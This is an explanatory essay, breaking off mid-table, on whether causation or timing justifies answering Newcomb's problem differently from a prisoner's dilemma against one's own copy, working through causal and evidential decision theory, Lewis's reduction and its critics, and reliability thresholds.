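# Can causation or timing justify treating Newcomb's problem differently from a game against one's own copy?

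## What are Newcomb's problem and the mirror game?

Newcomb's problem and the mirror game are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. In Newcomb's problem, a person chooses after someone has forecast her choice. In the mirror game, she plays against a copy of herself. The forecast and the copy's move will very probably match what she does, but in the versions that philosophers argue about, she can do nothing to change either. Some people find it natural to rely on the match when they face the copy and to ignore it when they face the forecaster. Whether a difference in causation or timing can justify this depends on what makes a choice rational.

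### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this except what the forecast was.

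| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, thought up the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick introduced it to philosophers in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

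The two principles support different choices. Nozick restated them in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, his 1974 reply to readers' letters in Martin Gardner's Scientific American column. One argument uses expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If the agent takes both boxes, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it, and she will almost certainly get $1,000. If she takes only the opaque box, she will almost certainly get the million. So she should take only the opaque box. The other argument uses dominance, the principle that an agent should choose an option that is better in every possible state. The million is either in the opaque box or not. If it is, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. She gets $1,000 more with both boxes in either case, so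 she should take both.

Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. The rest proposed some form of cheating or denied that the situation could arise. Many one-boxers took the dominance argument for an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick thought this reading too simple, since a two-boxer expects to get $1,000 and still thinks taking both boxes is best.

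Some of the later disagreement arises because people use the name "Newcomb's problem" loosely. Gallow, reviewing the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, notes that its contributors do not all mean the same thing by it. José Luis Bermúdez counts a case as a Newcomb problem only if two leading decision theories disagree about it, while Huw Price and Yang Liu hold that in Newcomb's problem the agent should regard her choice as causing the earlier prediction. In the usual version, the choice does not influence the prediction in the everyday sense. It is the right version to compare with the mirror game, because the two are supposed to share this lack of influence.

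### The mirror game

The mirror game is a kind of prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. Nate Soares, a decision theory researcher, gave a clear example in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, a 2014 post on his blog Minding Our Way.

It starts from what he calls the token trade. One player sits in a red room with a green token, and the other sits in a green room with a red token. The red player can cash a red token for $200 but a green one for only $100, and the values are reversed for the green player. The players can't communicate. Each decides whether to give up her token, and the organiser passes any token given up to the other player. Each ends up with $200 if both give and $100 if both keep. If only one gives, she ends up with nothing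 and the other gets $300 for both tokens.

| | Other player gives | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | You $200, other $200 | You $0, other $300 |
| You keep | You $300, other $0 | You $100, other $100 |

Keeping dominates giving, just as two-boxing dominates one-boxing. Soares's "mirror token trade" changes only the opponent, who is now the player's clone. Both reason in the same way from the same starting point, so realistically they get either $200 each or $100 each. Soares thinks that a theory on which the player should still keep her token has failed where "it seems insane to fail".

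"Playing against yourself" can describe three quite different situations, however, and people's confidence about one of them can easily leak into another.

- In the **reflection version** the opponent is a mirror image or an imitator, and your move causes the opponent's move. Hold out the token and the figure in the glass holds one out too.
- In the **copy version** the opponent is a separate duplicate who decides as you do because both of you come from one template. Neither move causes the other.
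- In the **program version** you choose one program in advance and the organiser runs it for both players. Your single choice causes both moves.

The Minding Our Way post moves between the last two. A clone in a green room does not see quite what the original sees in a red one, so the players might conceivably differ. In a parenthesis, Soares removes this asymmetry by having the player write a deterministic program that cannot distinguish red from green and plays against a copy of itself. But this also changes the case. The person who writes the program now settles both moves with one act, so writing a program that gives requires no unusual theory of rationality.

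Only the copy version is seriously disputed. In the reflection and program versions, the player's cooperation causes the opponent's, so a theorist who cares only about effects can cooperate. In the copy version, as Soares points out, one player's decision has no causal effect on the other's once the copying is over. Philosophers discussed this case long before anyone described it in terms of tokens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it as a prisoner's dilemma between "psychological twins", who think alike and know that they do, and Leslie (1991) places an agent's double in the other half of a symmetrical universe.

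### Two ways to value an option

Everyone in the debate accepts that dominance needs some restriction. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates why with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she will have more fun if she doesn't study. Not studying therefore dominates, but the reasoning is plainly bad because her chance of passing depends on whether she studies. Schwarz supposes she gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. With the values he assigns to passing and to fun, studying scores 0.1 and not studying scores −0.6.

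The student's argument fails because its states, passing and failing, are not independent of her acts. Independence can be probabilistic or causal. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning that the agent performs the act does not change the state's probability. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. The student's states depend on her acts in both senses, so nobody disagrees about her case. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice. The copy's move is likewise causally but not probabilistically independent of the player's, so in both cases one has to decide which kind of independence matters.

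Evidential decision theory requires the probabilistic kind and judges an option by how good the world probably is, given that one takes it. Causal decision theory requires the causal kind and judges an option by what it would cause, holding fixed whatever the option does not influence. Gallow writes both rules in the same notation. A is an act, and S₁, S₂ and so on are states, exactly one of which obtains and none of which the act influences. Pr stands for the agent's probabilities and V for how much she values an outcome.

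Evidential value of A = Σ Pr(Sᵢ | A) × V(Sᵢ & A)

Causal value of A = Σ Pr(Sᵢ) × V(Sᵢ & A)

Σ means adding up the terms for all the states. Pr(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of state Sᵢ given that the agent performs A, and Pr(Sᵢ) is the state's unconditional probability. The formulas differ only in which of these probabilities they use as weights. An evidential theorist lets the weights change with the act, because the act is evidence about which state obtains, while a causal theorist uses the same weights for every act.

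The causal formula works only with states the agent can't influence, such as "I would pass if I studied but not otherwise", rather than "I pass the exam". David Lewis built his version of the theory from such states, each a complete account of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Allan Gibbard and William Harper instead weighted outcomes by the probability of a conditional, "if I did A, then S would obtain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as variants of one theory, and both give the same answer to Newcomb's problem.

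### Both games worked through

Suppose that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. Soares's follow-up post, *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, gives the causal calculation for the boxes. Let p be her probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth

$1,000,000 × p

and two-boxing is worth

$1,000,000 × p + $1,000.

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is, so a causal theorist need not form any view about what the predictor did. The same reasoning applies to the token trade. Let q be the player's probability that her copy gives. Giving is worth $200 × q, and keeping is worth $300 × q + $100 × (1 − q) = $200 × q + $100. Keeping is therefore worth $100 more for every value of q, even if the player is nearly certain that her copy will give.

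An evidential theorist cannot leave the probabilities open in this way. She needs a figure for reliability, the probability that the forecast, or the copy's move, matches what the agent does. Take 99% in both games, whichever option the agent chooses. For the boxes the sums are

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and for the tokens they are

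Giving: 0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $0 = $198

Keeping: 0.01 × $300 + 0.99 × $100 = $102.

So the evidential theorist takes one box and gives her token, and the causal theorist takes two boxes and keeps hers.

One-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever reliability exceeds 50.05%, well below 99%, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out this threshold. In the token trade the stakes are closer together, so giving has the higher value only above 75%. At 60%, an evidential theorist would take one box ($600,000 against $401,000) but keep her token ($120 against $180), treating the two games differently while following the same rule. A fair test of whether causation or timing justifies different treatment must therefore use the same reliability in both games and set it above 75%.

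Two newer theories recommend the same choices as evidential theory in both games, but for different reasons. Under functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it. *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, gives a similar rule for "logical" decision theories in general. If the predictor modelled her procedure and the copy runs it, both the forecast and the copy's move depend on that output, so she should take one box and give her token. Under updateless decision theory, she should follow the policy that looks best from a standpoint before her observations. From that standpoint, one-boxing goes with a full box and giving goes with getting a token in return, so the theory's defenders also one-box and give.

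### The mixed pattern and what would justify it

Someone might give her token to her copy but take both boxes from the predictor. If reliability is 99% in both games, none of these four theories supports both choices. Causal theory recommends taking both boxes and keeping the token, while the other three recommend taking one box and giving the token. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, says that one-boxing and cooperating with a like-minded partner are a single opinion, and that two-boxing and refusing to cooperate are another. To defend her choices, someone would have to find a difference between the games that these theories miss, or show that one of the theories, properly applied, supports both choices.

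It is easy to find differences between the two cases. A copy shares the player's face and childhood, while the predictor may share neither. Nozick similarly observed in his 1991 lectures *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* that a judge who dislikes the result precedent supports can always find some feature that distinguishes the present case. He argued that pointing to this feature at best allows a new verdict and does nothing to support it. To support it, the judge needs a general principle, plausible on its face, that fits most of the old cases, the new one and some obvious hypothetical ones. She also needs a reason why the feature should make a difference.

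Applied to the mixed pattern, this gives three tests.

**One rule has to cover both cases.** Someone who calculates evidential value against a copy and causal value against a predictor is using two rules. She needs a further rule for when to use each, and the remaining tests then apply to that rule.

**The rule needs support apart from these two verdicts.** "Cooperate with copies and take both boxes from predictors" covers both cases, but only by listing them. Nozick compares general principles with scientific laws and contrasts both with accidental generalisations. If all the coins in his pocket happen to be dimes, it doesn't follow that another coin would be a dime if he put it there. A scientific law does support conclusions about new cases, and so should a principle of choice. It should apply to imperfect copies and mediocre predictors, with results its defender can accept.

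**The rule has to depend on something that an agent has reason to care about.** A player who wants money has no reason to care whether the other party has a face, unless faces are connected with something that affects what she gets. Without such a connection, she has no reason to follow a rule against relying on any match with a faceless party, even though the rule would be perfectly general and might fit many people's reactions. Causal influence is a better candidate, since people usually act to bring things about. But causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether influence still matters in this way in cases built to separate it from evidence, so a defender of the mixed pattern cannot simply assume that it does.

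These demands apply to both sides. In his reply in Gardner's column, Nozick warned against trying to settle a hard case by presenting a similar, clear case and challenging the other side to explain the difference. Whatever makes one case clear and the other hard may also be a reason to decide them differently. The person who offers the parallel must therefore explain why the hard case is less clear, without giving a reason for a different verdict. A one-boxer who tells a two-boxer "but you would cooperate with your own copy" must give such an explanation.

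Failing to find a rule would not quite refute the mixed pattern either. Nozick allows that a correct judgment might not follow from any acceptable principle, and that a person may not have been clever enough to find the principle she needs. But he advises someone who cannot find one to reconsider the verdict she wanted.

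## Are they the same decision problem?

If the two games are the same decision problem and differ only in incidental details, there is no reason to answer them differently. David Lewis argued in 1979 that they are the same problem. He changed Newcomb's problem one detail at a time until it became a prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who takes both boxes in the first and cooperates in the second has to say which change justifies the different choice.

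### From a predictor to a fellow prisoner

Lewis first restates the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's prizes. Two prisoners sit in separate rooms, and each can take or leave a transparent box containing $1,000. If a prisoner leaves hers, her partner receives $1,000,000 in an opaque box. If both leave the thousand, each gets the million. If both take it, each gets $1,000. If only one takes it, she gets $1,001,000 and her partner gets nothing. Each prisoner's payoffs are then the same as in Newcomb's problem, with "my partner leaves the thousand" in place of "the predictor forecast one-boxing".

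From one prisoner's side, three facts fix the decision:

1. She can take a thousand or leave it.
2. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she gets it.
3. She gets the million if and only if her partner leaves the thousand.

An agent facing the predictor is in the same position, except that her million depends on a forecast that she will leave the thousand. Lewis connects the forecast to the partner by removing features of the forecast that don't affect her decision. He says the forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the choice can't influence it, and nobody has to believe it. If a computer ran the forecasting process and triggered a machine that puts the money in the box, the agent would face the same choice even if nobody had formed an opinion about her. She only needs to know that her million depends on a "potentially predictive process", meaning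 one whose outcome could justify a prediction, whether or not anyone makes it.

Lewis has in mind a process of simulation, in which someone puts a replica of the agent in a replica of her predicament and sees whether it takes its thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model, or a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It could also be fairly inaccurate, because the million is so much larger than the thousand that the two conceptions of rationality recommend different choices even when the process does little better than chance. The most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same predicament, such as a fellow prisoner. Whether the agent gets her million then depends on whether her partner leaves the thousand. Since the partner can reason in the same way about her, Lewis concludes that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb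 problems side by side.

Lewis's argument makes the prisoner's dilemma a special case of Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't make every Newcomb problem a prisoner's dilemma. A predictor who works from a questionnaire, for example, is not a second prisoner. Sobel argues in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that the converse holds for only some versions, those in which the predictor, like the chooser, would rather see one box taken and predicted than two boxes taken and predicted. But the mixed pattern depends on the direction Lewis argues for. If the copy game has everything that makes Newcomb's problem hard, someone who gives her token to the copy has already answered a Newcomb problem.

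Lewis would take the thousand in both games, however alike the prisoners are and however certain they are of deciding alike, because his choice would not affect whether he got the million. This reason is separate from the reduction. A one-boxer can accept every step of the reduction and argue that, since cooperating with a copy is obviously right, so is taking one box. Lewis did think the reduction useful against people who refuse to have intuitions about "goofball cases", since prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life. They then have a reason to answer the question, although the reduction does not establish which answer is right.

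### Objections to the reduction

Jordan Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that some prisoner's dilemmas are not Newcomb problems, even when each player is nearly certain that both will choose alike. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, sets out the objection and defends Lewis against it. Sobel noticed that a player can expect a match even if her choice is no evidence of the other player's. Suppose she is 99% sure that she will keep her token and, on separate grounds, 99% sure that the other player will keep his. The probability that they match is about 98%. But because her grounds are separate, the probability that he gives would still be only 1% if she gave. Even an evidential theorist would keep the token, since giving has an expected value of $2 and keeping has one of $102. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, each choice has to be strong evidence for the corresponding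 forecast.

Badici grants that such cases exist but replies that Lewis never relied on them. Another player is a good replica because she reasons similarly, and two people can be likely to do the same thing without reasoning similarly. In any case, Sobel's point doesn't apply to an exact copy, because he counts psychological twins among the prisoner's dilemmas that are Newcomb problems. But it does show that "we will probably do the same" is not enough to state a copy's reliability, because the player has to expect a match both if she gives and if she keeps.

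José Luis Bermúdez's objection is more threatening to the copy case. He argued in 2013 that a player can treat her partner's move as a forecast of her own only if she is confident that they are alike enough to simulate each other. But a player that confident can't take seriously the outcomes in which one gives and the other keeps. Bermúdez holds that players in a genuine prisoner's dilemma take all four outcomes seriously, so the confidence that turns the game into a Newcomb problem also stops it from being a prisoner's dilemma.

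Badici answers that Lewis needs no such confidence. Lewis's condition requires only some process whose outcome could justify a prediction, and a poor replica's move could justify a poor prediction. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also judges the counterargument unsound. Badici's answer works for ordinary prisoners, who are rarely much alike. But a player facing an exact copy has the confidence that worries Bermúdez, so Lewis needs a different defence. Schmidt-Petri offers one in *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a review of the essay collection of the same name. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing her own move alone. On the usual assumptions, rational players can reach no other outcome, yet nobody infers from this that there is no game.

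The comparison is imperfect, since game theorists rule out the other three outcomes by reasoning from the payoffs, while the players' likeness rules out two of them before anyone considers the payoffs. Bermúdez may therefore be right that an exact copy makes for an odd prisoner's dilemma. But a nearly perfect predictor makes two of Newcomb's four outcomes just as hard to take seriously. Even if this means the copy game isn't a genuine prisoner's dilemma, it doesn't make the game any less like Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't support the mixed pattern.

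In later papers Bermúdez instead distinguished strategic choices from parametric ones. In a strategic choice, what is rational for each player depends partly on what is rational for the other. In a parametric choice, one agent chooses and the environment determines the rest. He considers Newcomb's problem parametric because the predictor in effect knows what the player will choose, makes no real choice, and has no preferences over the outcomes. Badici disputes all three reasons, arguing that a reliable predictor may still be wrong, could have predicted otherwise, and presumably prefers true predictions to false ones.

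The last of those replies is a little strained, since a machine could fill the boxes without preferring anything. A copy does want money and does choose, so the games really do differ here, but it is unclear how this difference could affect the player's decision. A causal theorist keeps the token whatever the copy is likely to do, so the copy's motives are irrelevant to her choice. An evidential theorist needs only the probability of a matching move given each of her options. The copy's motives may help explain that probability, but they add nothing once she has it.

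Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, objects that real-life dilemmas come in series. Two nations repeatedly decide whether to raise trade barriers, and two manufacturers with no other competitor repeatedly set prices against each other. Always taking the dominant option is a bad policy in such a series, so Woodward denies that lessons from a single Newcomb problem carry over. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, had already used repetition to explain why people disagree about how many boxes to take. He argues that two-boxing is right when the game happens once and one-boxing is right when it repeats indefinitely.

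A causal theorist can agree about any series in which today's choice affects tomorrow's forecasts or the partner's later moves, but the game against an exact copy is played only once. Repetition may explain some of the feeling that one ought to cooperate with a copy. People have long experience of partners who remember how they behaved, and almost none of predictors, so they may bring a habit of cooperation to the game against a copy but not to Newcomb's problem. That would explain the mixed pattern without justifying it, because there is no later round in which the copy could reward cooperation.

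Simon Burgess's causal analysis of Newcomb's problem distinguishes it from some prisoner's dilemmas, but not from a game against an exact copy. He treats Newcomb's problem as a common-cause problem, in which some earlier state of the agent, such as a state of her brain, produces both the forecast and the choice. He also divides it into two stages. Until the predictor has finished gathering information, the agent can influence the forecast by committing herself to one box. After that, he argues, she should take both. Two strangers arrested for the same robbery may have no such common cause, and neither had an earlier chance to influence what the other would do. If so, their dilemma has a different causal structure from Newcomb's problem. In a game against an exact copy, however, the template is a common cause of both moves, and anyone who commits herself before the copying passes the commitment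 on to her duplicate.

Schmidt-Petri reports the game theorist Ken Binmore's view that defecting is clearly rational in a single prisoner's dilemma. Binmore calls the usual argument for cooperating with one's copy the "fallacy of the twins". The argument is that we are alike, so we will do the same thing; we would both do better by cooperating; so I should cooperate. The last step is suspect. A player who compares "we both cooperate" with "we both defect" is choosing between pairs of moves, but she makes only one of the moves. If one choice settled both, there would be only one player and no dilemma.

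This is a fair criticism of anyone who moves without argument from the copy version to the program version. It is less effective against an evidential theorist, who admits that she controls only one move and says that it is evidence about the other. Either way, the criticism does not distinguish the games, because it applies equally to an argument for one-boxing that treats the agent as choosing between "one box, correctly forecast" and "two boxes, correctly forecast". Someone who accepts Binmore's criticism should keep her token and take both boxes.

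### Certainty and impossible outcomes

Many people would say they trust the copy because it *must* do what they do, while a predictor only has a good record. In 1969 Nozick also distinguished certainty from near-certainty. He defended taking both boxes if the predictor is almost certainly right, but only one if the predictor cannot be wrong.

Neither the causal nor the evidential calculation gives a reason to change the verdict when reliability reaches 100%. Two-boxing still has a $1,000 advantage on the causal calculation. On the evidential calculation, one-boxing is already worth $998,800 more at 99.99% reliability, and $999,000 more at 100%. Someone who two-boxes at 99.99% and one-boxes at 100% therefore reverses her decision because of a hundredth of a percentage point, which adds only $200 to the evidential advantage of one-boxing.

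A track record can't make a prediction certain either, as a story in Leslie illustrates. The narrator has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, always deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could, and a Professor Laplace has predicted him correctly every time. By the rule of succession, the historical Laplace's formula for estimating a probability from a record of successes, the probability that the next prediction is correct is 20,001/20,002, which is extraordinary evidence but not certainty. But a copy made of flesh is no more certain to match, because a noise in one corridor could start one of the two players on a different line of thought.

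Someone might still adopt the general rule "rely on a match only if it is perfect". This rule separates perfect matches from imperfect ones, and both games can involve either kind. Under it, she would cooperate with an infallible copy and take both boxes from a fallible predictor. But she would also take one box from an infallible predictor, and keep her token when playing a copy that might differ from her once in a million games.

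A related proposal is to delete the mismatched outcomes before choosing. In the discussion under the Minding Our Way post on the mirror token trade, one reader argued that causal theory goes wrong by calculating the value of outcomes that cannot occur. If the clones always match, "I keep and my clone gives" is not a legitimate outcome, and the player should not evaluate it, just as a chess program should not evaluate an illegal move. Without the mismatches, the player gets $200 for giving and $100 for keeping, so giving is better.

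| | What remains after deleting mismatches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token trade | Both give: $200. Both keep: $100. | Give |
| Newcomb's problem | One box, correctly forecast: $1,000,000. Two boxes, correctly forecast: $1,000. | Take one box |

The reader applied the deletion to both games and got cooperation in the game against one's copy and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. So even if the deletion is legitimate, it doesn't support treating the two games differently.

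Other readers doubted that deleting outcomes is legitimate. One replied that a theory with deletions is incomplete until it specifies which outcomes to delete, and that often an outcome is only very improbable and should not be deleted. Another argued that only one outcome is possible for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, so deleting every impossible outcome would leave nothing to choose between. The defender replied that a chess program is deterministic too and still distinguishes legal moves from good ones. But the rules of chess define which moves are legal without reference to what the program will do. No comparable rule allows the player to suppose that she gives when she will in fact keep, yet forbids her to suppose that her copy acts differently from her.

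A causal theorist can also reply that the cell for "I keep, my copy gives" records what she would get by keeping *if* her copy is in fact giving. She needs that figure to compare her options with the copy's move held fixed, and using it doesn't commit her to predicting that outcome. Suppose that two deterministic copies have both kept their tokens, and someone asks what would have happened if one of them had given. One could answer that the other would have given too, because they run alike, or that it would still have kept, because nothing in the first room affects the second. Given how the copies work, the supposition contradicts the facts, and both answers follow logically from a contradiction. To prefer one of them, a theorist must already have a view about what to hold fixed.

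### The size of the prizes

Reliability short of certainty affects the two games differently for a reason that has nothing to do with copies or predictors. Lewis gives a threshold for when evidential theory departs from dominance, and it depends only on the ratio of the prizes. Let T be the value of the thousand, M the value of the million, and r the ratio T/M. Let a be the probability that the process predicts correctly given that the agent takes the thousand, and b the probability that it does so given that she leaves it. Then:

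Taking the thousand is worth T + (1 − a) × M.

Leaving it is worth b × M.

Leaving is better when b × M exceeds T + (1 − a) × M. Dividing by M and rearranging, this happens when a + b is greater than 1 + r, or in other words when the average of a and b is greater than

(1 + r)/2.

Because only the average counts, the process can be poor at recognising people who will leave the thousand. Suppose it detects every taker (a = 1) but only 0.2% of leavers (b = 0.002), so its average reliability is 0.501. Taking the thousand then yields $1,000 for sure, while leaving it gives a 0.2% chance of a million, worth $2,000 on average. Evidential theory therefore recommends leaving the thousand, although someone who does so will almost certainly get nothing.

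The same formula applies to the token trade. A player gains $100 by keeping her own token, whatever the other player does, and $200 by receiving the other's token, whatever she does herself, so r is 0.5. In Badici's version with prison sentences, each prisoner serves nine years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, she goes free and her partner serves ten years. Confessing saves a prisoner one year, and her partner's silence saves her nine. Badici also describes two boxes, of which the opaque one holds at most $1,100.

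| Game | Smaller prize | Larger prize | r | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Prison sentences | 1 year | 9 years | 0.111 | 0.556 |
| Token trade | $100 | $200 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Badici's smaller opaque box | $1,000 | $1,100 | 0.909 | 0.9545 |

The formula assumes that each prize is worth the same whether or not the player also gets the other. Not every prisoner's dilemma meets this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) requires only that the four payoffs be ranked in this order: defecting alone is best, then cooperating together, then defecting together, then cooperating alone. But its example of an exchange does meet the condition. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each values the other's cap at k times their own. The ratio r is then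 1/k. With k = 2 and caps worth $100 to their present owners, the payoffs are those of the token trade. With k = 1,000 and caps worth $1,000, they are those of Newcomb's problem. The two payoff tables therefore differ only in how much the players value the caps.

A reliability of 60% is above the threshold for Newcomb's problem but below the one for the token trade, so an evidential theorist takes one box but keeps her token. She would give the token if the trade had Newcomb's prizes. Below a game's threshold, evidential and causal theorists agree that one should defect, and Lewis doesn't mind whether such a case is still called a Newcomb problem.

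The opposite pattern, giving to the copy while taking both boxes, is the one that needs explaining. An evidential theorist could choose this way if she trusted the copy at 99% and thought the predictor no better than a coin toss. Some people may well reason like this, because they can picture how a duplicate comes to match them, while a being that forecasts human choices sounds fraudulent or made up. But mild scepticism isn't enough to justify taking both boxes, since Newcomb's threshold is so close to one half. Someone whose confidence in the predictor falls below that threshold is no longer answering the question as posed, in which the predictor is reliable.

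### Caring about the copy

Someone might give her token simply because she wants the copy to have it. Giving costs her $100 and brings the copy $200, whatever the copy does. If she values each dollar of the copy's at more than half a dollar of her own, giving is better even by the causal theorist's rule. One-boxing has no comparable effect, since leaving the thousand only saves the predictor the $1,000 that the agent gives up. An agent who cared about the predictor's money as much as her own would therefore be indifferent to leaving it.

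An agent can therefore consistently give to the copy and take both boxes. One rule covers both games, has independent support, and depends on something the agent cares about. But a player with these preferences is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because keeping no longer dominates once she counts everything she wants. Schmidt-Petri's review describes a similar warning from the philosopher Daniel Hausman that a game that looks like a prisoner's dilemma in money may not be one for the players, who may care about each other's payoffs.

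The organiser can test whether players give away their tokens out of concern for their copies by paying only one of the two. She tells each player, in the same words, that her own winnings will be genuine and the other's counterfeit. This is true only for the original, but the two still match because they heard the same message. A player who believes it has no reason to enrich her copy. Her own payoffs are unchanged, so the causal and evidential calculations are too. A player who wanted to give her token before but now wants to keep it was being generous, while one who still wants to give it is relying on the match.

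If the replica receives no payoff and its move decides what the original receives, the original faces something very close to Newcomb's problem. The replica is the simulation in the intermediate step of Lewis's reduction. The predictor works by copying the player, and the stakes are the smaller ones from the token trade.

A player who notices that her copy has heard the same announcement may wonder which of them she is. This can matter even to a causal theorist. Suppose an agent facing the boxes thinks it equally likely that she is the original or a simulation run earlier to produce the forecast. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the original to find $1 million. If she is the original, it costs her $1,000. She therefore has a causal reason to take one box as long as she values the original's dollars at more than a thousandth of her own. This reason depends on the predictor running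 conscious simulations and wouldn't arise if the predictor studied handwriting, so it distinguishes between kinds of predictors, not between predictors and copies.

### Being the copy

The payments in the copy game are hard to reconcile with the idea that the copy literally "is me", which people sometimes give as a reason for treating that game differently. Even if the player and her copy were one person before the copying, they are now in separate rooms with separate prizes. If the player gives and her copy keeps, the copy leaves with $300 and she leaves with nothing, and she can't spend the copy's money.

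People may mean that they would count the copy's good fortune as their own. This is the fullest form of concern for the copy, and it changes what the player wants in the way just described. Or they may mean that when the player decides for herself, she decides for both. This is true in the program version. In the copy version, functional and causal theorists disagree about whether there is a sense in which one decision settles both.

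A more modest meaning is that the copy thinks as she does, so its choice is an excellent guide to hers. But something can think as she does without being her in a sense that would make her care about it. Lewis's replicas range from a flesh-and-blood duplicate through a pattern of bits to marks on paper, and any of them is a good predictor if it matches the agent in the respects relevant to her decision. If the marks on paper match her as exactly as the duplicate does, they are equally good evidence of what she will do. A player who relies on the duplicate but ignores the paper has to explain what difference being made of flesh makes.

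There are good ethical reasons to treat the two problems differently. A duplicate can suffer, and perhaps a perfect simulation can too, so an experimenter should hesitate to cause either one pain just to learn how the original would react. Inferring the reaction from general knowledge of human beings doesn't raise this concern. But this difference doesn't change how much money a player can expect from giving up her token.

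### How people answer

There is less evidence about what people choose than confident talk of intuitions suggests. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking two boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. The survey did not ask about a game against one's own copy, so it leaves open how many of the two-boxers would cooperate in that game.

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came closer to comparing the two problems in 1992. Princeton students played a series of single prisoner's dilemmas for money, each against a different opponent. In some rounds they learned the opponent's move before choosing. The cooperation rate was 3% when students knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know. Forty students also faced a version of Newcomb's problem in which a computer program had supposedly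 predicted their choice from their earlier decisions in the session, and 65% of them took only one box.

Many students cooperated when they didn't know the opponent's move, but few did once they knew it, whichever move it was. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people sometimes act as if their choice could affect an outcome that is already settled, even when they don't believe it can. If that is right, the same tendency would favour both cooperation and one-boxing. But the opponents were other students, with no special likeness to the player, and the percentages describe groups, so we can't tell from them how many individuals cooperated with an opponent and then took both boxes.

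Neither study had the same people play against both an exact copy and a predictor, so neither measures how common the mixed pattern is. An experiment to measure it would also need to use the same prizes and stated reliability in both games, pay only one of the two copies, and ask participants whether they believed in the predictor. Otherwise, someone might give her token and take both boxes only because she cared about her copy or doubted the prediction.

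## Does it matter that the prediction comes before the choice?

Two-boxers often point out that the predictor has finished. The million is in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now can put it there. A copy that has yet to move seems different, because nothing has settled what it will do. As an argument for the mixed pattern, this goes as follows:

1. When the agent chooses between the boxes, the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty.
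2. When she decides about her token, her copy has not yet moved.
3. An agent comparing her options must hold fixed whatever is already settled, but need not hold fixed what is still unsettled.
4. So she must hold the contents of the box fixed, which makes taking both boxes better. She need not hold the copy's move fixed, so she can rely on the match and give her token.

The third step, the timing rule, applies to both games without mentioning copies or predictors, and people follow something like it whenever they stop worrying about the past. But the second step describes only one version of the copy game. Lewis made no assumption about whether his two prisoners chose at the same time or one after the other, and the token trade works just as well if the copy chose yesterday.

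### Changing only the times

One can test the timing rule by changing when events happen and keeping everything else the same, including the fact that the agent's choice influences neither the prediction nor the copy's move. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain on Monday and she chooses at noon on Wednesday. A computer calculates the forecast from the scan, and a machine then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. A fast computer finishes on Tuesday, while a slow one finishes on Thursday, so the agent has to wait for her box. The slow computer runs in a sealed room, where no information about her choice can reach it. Both computers run the same program on the same scan and produce the same forecast.

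The timing of the copy's move can shift in the same way if the organiser wakes the two players on different days. But if one player learns that her copy has already moved and the copy learns the opposite, they are no longer in quite the same position. As with the counterfeit winnings, the organiser can keep them matched by giving both the same message.

| When the prediction or the copy's move happens | Timing rule, Newcomb's problem | Timing rule, copy game | Causal theory | Evidential theory |
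|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's choice | Take both boxes | Keep the token | Take both boxes, keep the token | Take one box, give the token |
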